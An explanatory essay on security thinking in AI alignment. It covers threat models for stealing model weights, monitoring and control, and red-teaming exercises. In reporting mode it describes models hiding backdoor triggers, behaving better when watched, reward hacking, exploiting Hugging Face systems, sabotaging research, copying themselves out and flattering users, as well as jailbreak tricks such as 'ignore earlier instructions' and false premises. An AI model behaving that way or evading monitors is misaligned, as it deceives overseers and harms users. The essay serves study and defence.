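The same critic accepted that the training algorithm is neutral, but pointed out that the model it produces may reason against its developers. Developers choose the data and the scoring rule before they know what kind of model will result. If most choices lead to a misaligned model, developers need a security mindset when making them.

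Pope and his critic agreed on a lot. Pope accepted that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, that users already attack chatbots, and that clever prompts defeated ChatGPT fairly easily. His critic accepted that the algorithm isn't trying to trick anyone. Yudkowsky also wants to avoid creating a hostile system rather than outwit one. They still disagree about how many of the ordinary ways of training a model would produce a hostile one, and neither side had a measurement.

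### How well the steps hold up

Training is a search in which an algorithm adjusts billions of weights in small steps, each in a direction that should improve the score. But it starts from one place and moves gradually, whereas AIXI considers every possible plan, so conclusions about AIXI don't carry over directly. Pope made a similar point about an old proposal to reward an AI for making people smile. Yudkowsky had predicted that such an AI would fill the universe with tiny smiling faces. Pope thought the proposal would probably fail, but not in that way. He reasoned that training reinforces whatever behavior earned reward, and a model gets no reward for a trick it never tries during training.

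The claim that hard search finds flaws is on firmer ground. Yudkowsky imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about $10^{2400}$ possibilities. Suppose $10^{100}$ of them make the program misbehave. A random input has this chance of being one of them:

$$\frac{10^{100}}{10^{2400}} = 10^{-2300}$$

A program can fail on so few inputs that testing a billion random ones a second would not reveal a failure before the end of the universe, yet someone who understands the program might find one quickly. Yudkowsky's security professional says the "optimization part" matters rather than the "adversary part", because any process that selects for unusual results can reach states that chance never would.

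*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* uses a biological experiment to show that selection can produce unwanted results without an adversary. Michael Wade repeatedly selected groups of insects that had few adults. Some groups became less fertile, as one might have hoped, but others developed more slowly or ate more of their own eggs and larvae. Each of these changes helped keep the number of adults low, which was all Wade had selected for.

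That essay goes further, arguing that any powerful learner tends to exploit its designers' false assumptions. If a programming model writes code with a flaw its overseers can't see, they will reward the model and so teach it to write more code like that. One commenter doubted that learning was always the problem, since a nuclear reactor built on a false assumption can fail without understanding anything. The commenter is right that false assumptions are dangerous in any machine, but training can also make a learner repeat behavior that was wrongly rewarded.

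Training will teach a model to exploit a flaw only if doing so raises its score, so the scoring system is the most exposed part. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that most alignment schemes rely on helper models to train or check the main one, and that these helpers are exploitable by default. When a helper stands in for human raters, the main model can raise its score by exploiting any of the helper's mistakes, so security thinking fits this case well even though nobody is attacking the system.

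Whether designers should presume failure depends partly on cost. A commenter on the Arbital article noted that some alignment proposals will fail for dull reasons, such as making AI a hundred times more expensive to run. Researchers might sensibly fix those problems first and become more cautious once they have something workable. The commenter guessed that early cryptographers would have been wise to do the same.

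Presuming failure also encourages false alarms. In a March 2023 post in LessWrong's *security mindset* collection, a writer called lc complained that security people have an incentive to list every conceivable attack, because people remember the warnings that came true and forget the rest. lc wanted to give credit only to people who demonstrate a failure, even if only in a toy program.

Pope pointed to a deeper difficulty, which is that alignment researchers often can't agree on what counts as a break. If a hacker reads a private file, security has clearly failed, but alignment researchers spent years debating whether training can produce self-reinforcing patterns that take over the search. One of them built a small example with 16 dimensions where this happened. Another raised the number of dimensions to 1,000, still far below any real model, and got very different results, but people still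 disagreed about what either result meant. A method can't survive "serious attack" until people agree on what would count as defeating it, so the third step is the weakest for now.

### Whether alignment must withstand hostile inputs

Paul Christiano had proposed a closer link between the fields in 2016, claiming that every alignment problem is also a security problem, and vice versa (quoted in *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset*). He argued that any serious failure that might arise naturally in an advanced AI would probably appear earlier, because an attacker would cause it on purpose. He used the term "AI control" for what is now called alignment, and *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"* (Christiano, 2016) defines it as getting AI systems to try to do the right thing.

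Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, hoped this was wrong. If alignment required a system to behave well on any input an adversary could devise, he doubted that anyone could achieve it. Christiano wanted to defend only against adversaries no smarter than the best AI that the available computing power could produce, but Dai didn't see how that helped. He knew of two ways to secure a computer system. One was to prove it secure, but nobody knew how to put "no smarter than the best AI" into a proof. The other was to find the flaws before the adversary did, but an adversary even slightly smarter than the defenders would find some they missed.

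Christiano's best hope was to train systems on the failures that testers find. Dai replied that a person has to judge what counts as a catastrophe, and that person won't be able to recognize some of them. Christiano then suggested improving a system in rounds, each making bad inputs harder to find. If every round halved the share of inputs that are bad, ten rounds would reduce it about a thousandfold. He thought the difficulty of finding a bad input was a better measure than the share, since one bad input that everybody can find is worse than a million that nobody can. But he said he had nothing close to a solution, and that the process wouldn't remove flaws introduced by the learning itself.

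Another participant described a failure that attackers would be unlikely to reveal first. A model might misbehave only when its input contains a certain password. Outsiders can't guess it, but the model could recognize it, or determine when to fail on its own. Christiano's claim therefore seems too strong, because although attackers will expose many alignment failures early, they won't expose those with triggers that only the model can identify.

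Dai's worry may be avoidable. Rohin Shah, who later led Google DeepMind's paper on AGI safety and security, argued in a discussion of the 2019 post *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* that developers should avoid creating a powerful adversary. They would then need very low failure rates, but not protection against something cleverer than themselves. Others replied that MIRI had the same aim but thought it much harder to achieve.

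Pope likewise denied that good values require perfect robustness. Extreme pain or exhaustion could make almost anyone behave badly, yet we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. He thought it mattered more whether a system avoids the situations that would corrupt it. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that image classifiers can be reliable enough for real use even though they are fooled by odd inputs that wouldn't fool a person. It still describes relying on strange motives in an AI smarter than people as extremely dangerous. People may not get a chance to correct an AI that wrongly decides to seize power, as they could with a classifier that mislabels a rare image.

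### Barak's rules and alarms

Boaz Barak, of OpenAI's alignment team, took a more practical position in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), writing for himself rather than his employer. He wants AI to show "robust reasonable compliance" with a written specification, rather than love humanity and work out the rest for itself. The AI should follow the specification exactly where it is clear, and elsewhere do what ordinary people, such as a jury, would find reasonable. It should also keep following the specification when adversaries supply part of its input, which matters more once AI agents read web pages and messages from strangers. He admitted that nobody knew how to achieve this.

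Barak accepts the drawback that a rule-following AI won't break the rules for a good cause, even when a brave person would. He would rather leave that choice to people.

Barak doesn't discuss how ordinary people, whose judgment his standard of reasonableness relies on, can be the source of a fault, as when raters' preferences make a chatbot sycophantic. A rater may just pick the nicer reply, without hearing evidence and deliberating as a jury does. Barak's test would catch flattery only if the people who apply it, or the models that imitate them, behave more like jurors.

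Barak also ranks detection above prevention. He quotes his former colleague Butler Lampson, who used to say that burglars stay away because of the alarm rather than the lock. Someone determined to build a weapon won't give up because a chatbot refuses to help. If 90% of the people who ask a biology question have good reasons, refusing everyone does a lot of damage.

The arithmetic favors alarms too. Suppose a model wrongly answers 5% of hostile requests, and an attacker makes 50 attempts. Now suppose instead that a monitor notices 5% of such requests:

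$$P(\text{at least one answer}) = 1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\% \qquad P(\text{never noticed}) = 0.95^{50} \approx 8\%$$

A safeguard that blocks only a modest share of attacks fails because attackers can keep trying, but a monitor that detects the same share is quite useful because repeated attempts are likely to trigger it. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, however, and an attacker who finds a wording that the monitor doesn't recognize can use it every time. Barak recognizes this problem and says that monitors must themselves withstand attack.

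NIST has since moved in a similar direction. It says a mathematical proof by one of its researchers, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), supports a shift to continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. That fits Dai's doubt that anyone could find every flaw in advance, but continuous updating helps less with a failure that does its damage before an update arrives.

### Evidence that would change minds

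Developers can check a prediction that follows from Pope's comparison. Suppose a lab finds that its model cheats on tests, and changes the training to bring the cheating down to 1%. It then trains a more capable model for longer, with the same fix. If the rate stays near 1% over several generations, Pope is right that training doesn't adapt as attackers do. If the rate climbs each time and the new cheats get around the old fix, the developers are in the position of elspood's client with its filters, which supports Yudkowsky's side. Studies of reward hacking from 2025 and 2026 are relevant, but a study of a single model can't settle the question, because the prediction is about whether a fix keeps working in later models.

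Where the failures occur also matters. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* compares weak oversight to a prison whose guards watch only one office block, so the prisoners dig their tunnel in another. If a model misbehaves at the same rate whether or not anyone is checking, it has ordinary bugs, which testing should find. But a model that behaves better when it can tell it is being tested is thinking back, which Pope said training does not do, and he has said that a security mindset would be appropriate in that case.

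The useful number for weighing Christiano's hope against Dai's doubt is how much work it takes to find an input that makes a model fail badly. Christiano's hope is more plausible if the amount of work keeps rising even when the newest models do the searching, while Dai's doubt is more plausible if each new model quickly finds failures that human testers and earlier models missed. Barak's approach would gain most from monitors that catch kinds of failure nobody thought to include in the specification.

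## Threat models

Someone with a security mindset can imagine ways to break almost anything, and no lab can defend against all of them. A threat model narrows the task by specifying what the lab is protecting, from whom, and what that adversary wants, knows and can do. Engineers can then say which attacks a safeguard should stop and which they have decided to accept the risk of.

### What a threat model contains

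A full threat model has six parts: the asset, the adversary, and the adversary's goal, knowledge, access and budget. A family that locks its front door has an implicit threat model. The asset is the television, and the adversary is a passing thief who wants something to sell, knows nothing about the house, can reach it only from the street and won't spend more than a few minutes on it. The lock makes sense against that thief but is useless against a former lodger who kept a key.

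Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, fill in the same parts for a frontier lab whose models are close to automating AI research. The assets are its most capable models, the research that would help a rival build similar ones, the data going in and the answers coming out. The adversary is a government running a top-priority operation, which they compare to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It wants to get the models or keep a rival from having them. Its experts know things that won't be public for years, and it may get in through employees, suppliers or the building itself. Shielding rooms so that nobody outside can pick up stray radio signals from the computers makes sense against this adversary, though it would waste money if the only threat were a lone hacker.

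Researchers who study attacks on machine learning learned the hard way to write these parts down. From 2013 they showed that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mistake one object for another. Others proposed defenses, many of which soon fell to attacks their inventors hadn't tried. In 2019 Carlini, Madry and seven co-authors published a guide to testing defenses, which told researchers to start from a precise threat model. A typical claim of robustness has this form:

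$$f(x+\delta) = y \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x$ is the image, $y$ is the right label, $\delta$ is the attacker's change, and $\varepsilon$ is the most the attacker may change any pixel. Without $\varepsilon$ the claim means little, because an attacker with no limit could swap in another picture. The researcher must also say whether the attacker knows the classifier's weights. Once both are stated, anyone can refute the claim with a single counterexample.

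Such a precise claim covers only the attacks it describes, so an attacker who rotates the image instead of adjusting its pixels is outside the threat model. Stating the problem clearly also hasn't solved it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) notes that more than a decade of research on these attacks has made little progress on robustness.

### Two tools from 1999

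Engineers need to know which attacks to expect, and a description of the adversary doesn't tell them. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, gave Microsoft's teams six kinds of threat to look for while a product was still a design, known by their initials as STRIDE. Microsoft used to ask its engineers to brainstorm, but found that they did much better with some structure. According to Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework*, engineers draw a diagram of how data moves through the system and look for threats at each element. The examples in the last column of the table below are invented.

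| Threat | Meaning | Property at stake | Example at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | Authentication | A thief logs in as a researcher |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | Integrity | An intruder edits the training data |
| Repudiation | Denying an action | Non-repudiation | An employee copies a file, and no log can prove it |
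| Information disclosure | Seeing data without permission | Confidentiality | An outsider downloads the weights |
| Denial of service | Overwhelming the system | Availability | A flood of requests takes the chatbot offline |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining permissions one shouldn't have | Authorization | A contractor's account takes over the training computers |

STRIDE helps a team find threats but doesn't rank them. For that, Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, draws a tree with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath. If any one of several ways will do (an OR node), the attack costs as much as the cheapest. If the attacker has to complete several steps (an AND node), the costs add up:

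$$C_{\text{OR}} = \min(c_1, \dots, c_n) \qquad\qquad C_{\text{AND}} = c_1 + \dots + c_n$$

In Schneier's example of a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, so that a bribe now costs $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to threaten the same person.

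An attack tree can also show that people are worrying about the wrong thing. Users of the email encryption program PGP used to argue about whether their keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long, even though an attacker could far more easily record what they typed. Schneier compared relying on a longer key to planting an enormous stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it.

### What it would cost to steal a model

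Consider an adversary who wants a copy of a lab's weights and can get it in any of three ways. With invented prices, bribing an insider costs $1 million, a software exploit costs $3 million, and corrupting a supplier costs $5 million. The lab then vets and monitors its staff so thoroughly that bribery costs $10 million. In millions of dollars:

$$\text{before: } \min(1, 3, 5) = 1 \qquad\qquad \text{after: } \min(10, 3, 5) = 3$$

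The lab has made bribery ten times as expensive but the theft itself only three times as expensive, because the adversary will switch to a software exploit. Spending more on watching staff would add no protection against this adversary. The lab should secure its software next, and its suppliers once an exploit costs more than $5 million.

Some controls change the structure of the attack tree. If two employees must approve any access to the weights, the adversary has to bribe both. The bribe becomes an AND node, and its cost doubles to $2 million. The real cost is probably higher, since the second employee may report the offer.

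A control on a step that all the attacks share is better still. Every thief in this tree has to get the weights out of the building, and the weights of a frontier model fill terabytes. Suppose the file is two terabytes and the hardware lets only ten kilobytes a second leave the network:

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes}}{10^{4} \text{ bytes per second}} = 2 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds} \approx 6.3 \text{ years}$$

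Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit of this kind to keep the weights in place even when other defenses fail. But a lab also has to send answers to customers. RAND, an American research organization, reports in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the experts it interviewed disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

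RAND also warns against relying on these cost estimates. Governments develop exploits in advance and reuse them, so an attack that would cost a newcomer $3 million may cost a government very little. If the exploit costs a government only $100,000, the lab's expensive defense against bribery makes no difference. The lab therefore needs a separate attack tree for each adversary.

A tree can also lack a branch for an attack such as distillation, in which someone trains a copycat model on the answers the original gives to the public, without touching its weights. A lab that used only the three-branch tree could secure all three branches perfectly and still lose much of what made its model valuable. RAND's 2024 report included distillation among its attacks. Lahav and Nevo, who both worked on that report, point out in their talk *The AI Security Landscape* that OpenAI later accused the Chinese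 company DeepSeek of distillation. OpenAI announced on its *Security* news page on September 30, 2026 that it had disrupted a coordinated distillation campaign.

### Protecting the weights

Labs protect model weights carefully because a thief could run the model without monitoring or filters. Lahav and Nevo add that someone with access to the system can remove many of its safety measures fairly easily. A lab's efforts to make its model refuse dangerous requests therefore depend partly on keeping the weights secure.

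Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) mainly recommends two-party control over every system that labs use to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models. Nobody has permanent access, and an employee who needs temporary access asks a coworker and gives a business reason. The paper also recommends two existing standards for secure software, NIST's Secure Software Development Framework and SLSA, which covers the software supply chain. Together they would give each model a chain of custody that people could trace back to the company that made it. Governments could require these practices of companies that wanted public contracts, and could share information with labs much as they do with banks. At the time, Anthropic was still putting these measures in place itself.

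Anthropic argued that the software standards would carry over because producing and deploying a model is "almost identical to building software". The comparison holds for the model file, since a chain of custody can show who made it and whether anyone has altered it since. But a chain of custody can't show that training taught the model to behave well, so a chatbot that flatters patients could still have a complete and accurate one.

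Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy two months later. By October 2024 its plans for ASL-3, the next level of security, included fake model weights as bait for intruders. In May 2025 it changed a footnote so that ASL-3 no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called the change minor. But bribing an insider is the cheapest attack in the invented tree, and a lab could now meet the standard without defending against some forms of it. The threat model was in writing, so outsiders could see what Anthropic had left out.

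RAND's report gave labs and governments a common scale. Its researchers listed 38 kinds of attack, from guessing passwords to a military takeover, and asked experts how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. They assigned each defense to the lowest level at which an attacker could plausibly use the attack it stops, and adjusted the lists after further discussion with the experts.

| Level | Whom the system can likely stop | Some of the measures |
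|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output; four independent layers |
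| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything below it. A lab can't make up for a gap in one area by spending more in another, because the adversary will use the gap, as with any OR node in an attack tree. The layers must also be independent, or one clever attack could defeat them all, which is why Yudkowsky's seven hidden keys gave so little protection.

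RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would keep out anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. It is hard to know who is right, because several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of such attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND said that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024, and defined it only as a system that could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most of these operations.

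The later SL5 draft aims to make the top level possible by 2028 or 2029. It starts with the slow work, such as constructing suitable buildings and persuading chipmakers to add security features. It thanks Clinton, Anthropic's deputy CISO, and Stuckey, OpenAI's CISO, among others.

The techniques that make models better are also worth stealing, as well as the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's method to these techniques and identifies 44 kinds of attack. An insight may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, so limiting outgoing data hardly helps. The paper's main remedy is to divide knowledge among staff so that few people know the whole. At the higher security levels, this would mean restrictions on travel, remote work and communication, which many researchers would hate.

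### From a scenario to a safeguard

Labs also use threat models to judge how dangerous a model would be if someone misused it. Under their frontier safety frameworks, which some governments now require in some form, staff describe a way that someone could cause great harm, work out which model ability would make it possible, and design a test for that ability. They then set a capability threshold and require stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it.

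A lab's threshold depends on the adversary it has in mind. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry, quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concerns a "novice" with basic relevant training. A model reaches it by giving that person meaningful help toward making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what tools available in 2021 could provide. Experts would need different help, so a lab worried about them would need another test. In March 2025, Anthropic added a separate threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programs. In May 2026, it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to fit its threat model better.

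OpenAI worked through the whole chain for cyberattacks in August 2026. It used a framework that OpenAI (2026) had described in May as still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. The scenario is an attack on well-defended critical systems. Such an attack normally takes a skilled team to find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working exploits, so a model becomes much more dangerous when it can do that team's work.

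According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. OpenAI's tests of Astra, an unreleased model, showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity. After testing Astra and consulting experts, OpenAI concluded on August 6 that it could not rule out the Critical level.

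OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, the company must also reduce the risk during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI therefore restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of its weights and paused any internal work with the model that didn't meet the new requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

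These precautions required substantial resources. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its expanded monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. That overhead gives a lab an incentive to find that its model is below the threshold, and the wording leaves some room to do so because someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how strong a defense makes a target "hardened". OpenAI's choice to act when it couldn't rule out the higher level is a good response to this problem because it treats uncertainty as a reason for caution.

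That rule becomes harder to apply as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting difficult and took more subjective judgment than it liked. Because of this uncertainty, it published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

### Filling in the form for a flattering chatbot

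A lab can put an adversary back in its threat model by treating the AI itself as an untrusted insider, as Thiergart and colleagues do for models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the lab's systems. This works less well for a sycophantic chatbot that tells a patient it is fine to stop taking heart medication.

The asset is the patient's health. Even this is a departure, since traditional red teams mostly look for harm to an organization, as Sinha and colleagues point out. The adversary is harder to name. The patient has an account and a subscription but isn't trying to hurt anyone, and the raters who preferred reassuring answers meant no harm either. The model may have no real goal beyond producing the kind of answer that earned reward in training. This leaves the lab with nothing to enter for the adversary's goal, access and budget. It would have the same problem if it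 stopped separating misuse from misalignment, a distinction that some people, including the AI researcher Richard Ngo, object to.

STRIDE doesn't help much when the chatbot flatters the patient, because the flattery doesn't harm files, passwords or network traffic. Its definition of a threat does cover accidents to those resources. Kohnfelder and Garg defined a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect on the system's resources, and they included files that someone deletes by mistake and data that a programming error corrupts. They also discussed "trust abuse", in which software from a trusted company violates a user's privacy, perhaps unintentionally, but they placed it outside the six categories.

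An attack tree works no better, because the easiest route to the bad outcome is an honest question. Asking one takes no effort, and the lab can't deter anyone by making it harder.

The frameworks have a similar gap, partly by design. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company tracks a capability when the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". These criteria are sensible for choosing a few catastrophes to prepare for, but sycophancy is a tendency rather than a capability, and much of its harm builds up slowly over many conversations. A lab could therefore follow the framework fully without ever testing for sycophancy.

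In August 2026, after its models exploited systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It named reward hacking and deception among the behaviors it wanted to reduce. It also disclosed that it had focused its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed tests of alignment and protection against misalignment alongside its safeguards against misuse.

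Safety engineers would instead start with a hazard analysis, in which they list the losses they want to prevent and ask how the system could cause them in ordinary use. One widely used method, STPA, comes from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. Engineers use it to find ways that a system's actions can be dangerous even when every part works as designed. The system may cause harm by taking an action, failing to take it, taking it at the wrong time, or stopping it too soon or too late.

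For the chatbot, this produces a list of failures that thinking about attackers would not reveal. The model might tell the patient that stopping the tablets is fine, or not mention calling a doctor. It might give the warning only after the patient has thrown the tablets away, or give it once and drop it when the patient pushes back. A lab can write a test for each of these failures.

The arithmetic also differs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a million people a month ask about their medicines, 2% of them want to stop one they need, the model agrees with 5% of those, and a filter misses 20% of the bad answers:

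$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.05 \times 0.20 = 200 \text{ bad answers a month}$$

If the lab halves either the model's rate of agreement or the filter's misses, 100 patients get bad advice. In the tree for stealing weights, work on any route but the easiest was wasted because the adversary would switch to the easiest one. Patients don't look for the weakest point, so an improvement to either the model or the filter reduces the number who get bad advice. But the calculation assumes that the filter misses flattering answers no more often than other bad ones. If the lab trained the filter on judgments from the same raters as the model, the filter may well miss the flattering answers that the model learned to give.

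In a hazard analysis, the lab would also consider how it would detect the harm. If it judges the chatbot by how often users click a thumbs-up button, it will count the patient who was glad to hear that the tablets were unnecessary as a success. OpenAI had this problem in 2025 with an update that made ChatGPT too flattering, which it later withdrew. A lab would have to measure something other than approval, for instance by having doctors review a sample of the answers that patients liked best.

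## Red teaming, bug bounties and disclosure

The usual way to test whether a lab's safeguards would stop the adversary described in a threat model is to have someone act as that adversary. Security engineers call this red teaming. AI labs adopted the term and some of the practice, then applied the term to many other activities.

### What a red team does

The "red" in red teaming comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces represented Prussia and red pieces represented the enemy. During the Cold War, RAND ran simulations for the US government with a red team playing the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency began using red teams to test classified computer systems.

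A security red team imitates a particular adversary. If a bank worries about a gang that gets in by tricking employees, its red team will send employees fake emails, even if the software has a more interesting flaw. Beforehand, the bank and the team agree on rules of engagement: which systems the team may attack, what it mustn't damage, how it will report and what legal protection it has. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* treats a blue team, which defends, as optional, but without one the bank learns only whether the attackers could get in, not whether anyone would have noticed them.

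Majumdar and colleagues want organizations to act on a red-team report by tracking each finding, ranking the findings by risk, fixing the important ones and checking that the fixes haven't caused new problems. They write that red teaming without this follow-up is "merely a performative exercise".

### How the word widened

In one of the first large red-teaming exercises on language models, Anthropic asked 324 American crowdworkers to make an AI assistant behave badly in open-ended conversation (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. Anthropic used the choices to train a second model that scores replies for harmlessness, then used those scores to make the assistant safer.

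The workers made 38,961 attacks on four versions of the assistant, each in three sizes. Only the version trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the replies people prefer, was harder to attack at larger sizes. Another version generated sixteen replies and showed the worker only the least harmful. It was the hardest to attack at every size, but often because its replies were evasive.

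Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged several weaknesses in their red teaming. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some of them used templates to work faster and earn more. Nobody had told the workers what "harmful" meant, and reviewers who reread a sample of the conversations often disagreed about which attacks had worked. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, or 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no. None of the workers attacked the model's ability to write code, and Anthropic's own staff found a whole class of role-play attacks that don't appear in the data.

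The workers in this exercise did not imitate any particular adversary, which a security engineer would expect a red team to do. Their work was closer to a survey of the ways a model could go wrong. But Anthropic did use the results to change its models, the step in red teaming that organizations most easily skip.

OpenAI instead relied on experts, whom it began recruiting in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It eventually engaged more than 50, from fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare. They tested early versions of GPT-4, then tested the model again after OpenAI added safeguards. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources, and concluded that it probably couldn't yet. OpenAI admitted that its experts were mostly highly educated people with ties to English-speaking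 Western countries, and that this had probably influenced which risks they looked for.

In a footnote to that report, OpenAI concedes that the term "red team" could confuse people and give "false assurances", and promises clearer terminology, though it kept the term for the time being. Another footnote mentions sycophancy as a known tendency that can worsen as models grow, so OpenAI knew about the problem two years before it had to withdraw a sycophantic update to ChatGPT.

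The largest of these early exercises took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, with White House support. Eight companies supplied models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*). Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics, according to the organizers' summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). Contestants submitted the conversations in which they thought they had succeeded, and judges decided whether they had. The success rates below come from ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*.

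| What contestants tried to get from the chatbot | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|
| Faulty math | 76% |
| False geography | 61% |
| False legal information | 45% |
| Favorable treatment of a minority that it refused to a majority | 40% |
| A claim that one group of people is worth less than another | 24% |
| An excuse for human rights violations | 20% |

These percentages show which attacks were easy, but not how often chatbots fail in ordinary use, because contestants sent in only 2,702 submissions. The best-known trick, telling the chatbot to ignore its earlier instructions, failed all 580 times. Starting from a false premise worked much better. One contestant asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the economy. Qatar isn't a significant producer, but the chatbot described its large reserves of high-quality ore.

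The organizers of the hacking contest noticed that ordinary users may accidentally steer a chatbot toward the answer they want to hear by sharing their opinions and personal details, as people do in conversation. The contest therefore documented a failure that can happen without a hacker. For example, a patient who tells a chatbot that they feel fine and would like to stop taking their tablets may steer it toward agreeing.

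Sven Cattell, who helped organize the event, later called it misnamed. He argued that keeping a model from saying embarrassing things and testing it for bias are not red teaming, because there is no adversary. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, had made a similar complaint soon after the event. It compared prompting a chatbot into misbehavior to ordinary stress testing of software, and pointed out that the narrow use of the term left out attacks such as stealing the model or poisoning its data. Both are right about the word, but the organizers would have had no reason to ask about false premises if they had insisted on the strict meaning.

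### The charge of security theater

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed six exercises, including the three above, and 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it or what should be reported. Crowdworkers typically had 30 to 50 minutes for a task and sought whatever harmful behavior was easiest to provoke, while two of the exercises ran for six or seven months before release. Only half of the exercises published any examples of the harmful behavior they found.

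All six red-teaming exercises found problems, and none led to a decision not to release the model. That may be because the labs fixed the problems, but they often gave too little detail for an outsider to tell. Feffer and colleagues also suspect that a lab's own testers may hesitate to recommend blocking a release, and that outside testers who would recommend it usually have no power to make it happen. They conclude that offering red teaming as the answer to every worry about AI verges on "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them safer.

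Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, go further and argue that such testing cannot support a guarantee even when people do it well. They borrow a result from software engineering. Each yes-or-no decision in a program can double the number of routes through it, so a program with 50 of them may have

$$2^{50} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{15} \text{ routes}$$

Checking every route through the program would take a computer about 36 years at a million routes a second. Testers instead check a sample and assume the rest behaves similarly, which they can't verify. A language model is even harder to test because people can type almost anything into it. Retraining the model on what the red team finds closes some gaps, but nobody knows how many remain.

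Spelda and Stritecky also argue that, because the tools can't deliver the safety regulators want, companies rely on announcements and visible routines instead. They say this changed the public image of AI safety until policymakers accepted testing as sufficient. Their main evidence is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which gave red teaming a prominent place and which the next administration rescinded in January 2025. The order shows that the government took up the practice, but Spelda and Stritecky offer no survey or other measurement to show that the public felt reassured. This political argument is much weaker than their argument about guarantees.

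Practitioners have answered that a test can be worth doing even if it guarantees nothing. Microsoft's red team, which attacks whole products rather than bare models, responded directly to the skeptics in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). One of the paper's eight lessons, also listed in an earlier workshop version (Bullwinkel, 2024), is that AI safety and security will never be "solved". CSET's *How to Improve AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls red teaming fundamental to understanding what these systems can do. The best reply comes from Feffer and colleagues themselves, who found that in all six of their cases red teaming exposed harmful behavior that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

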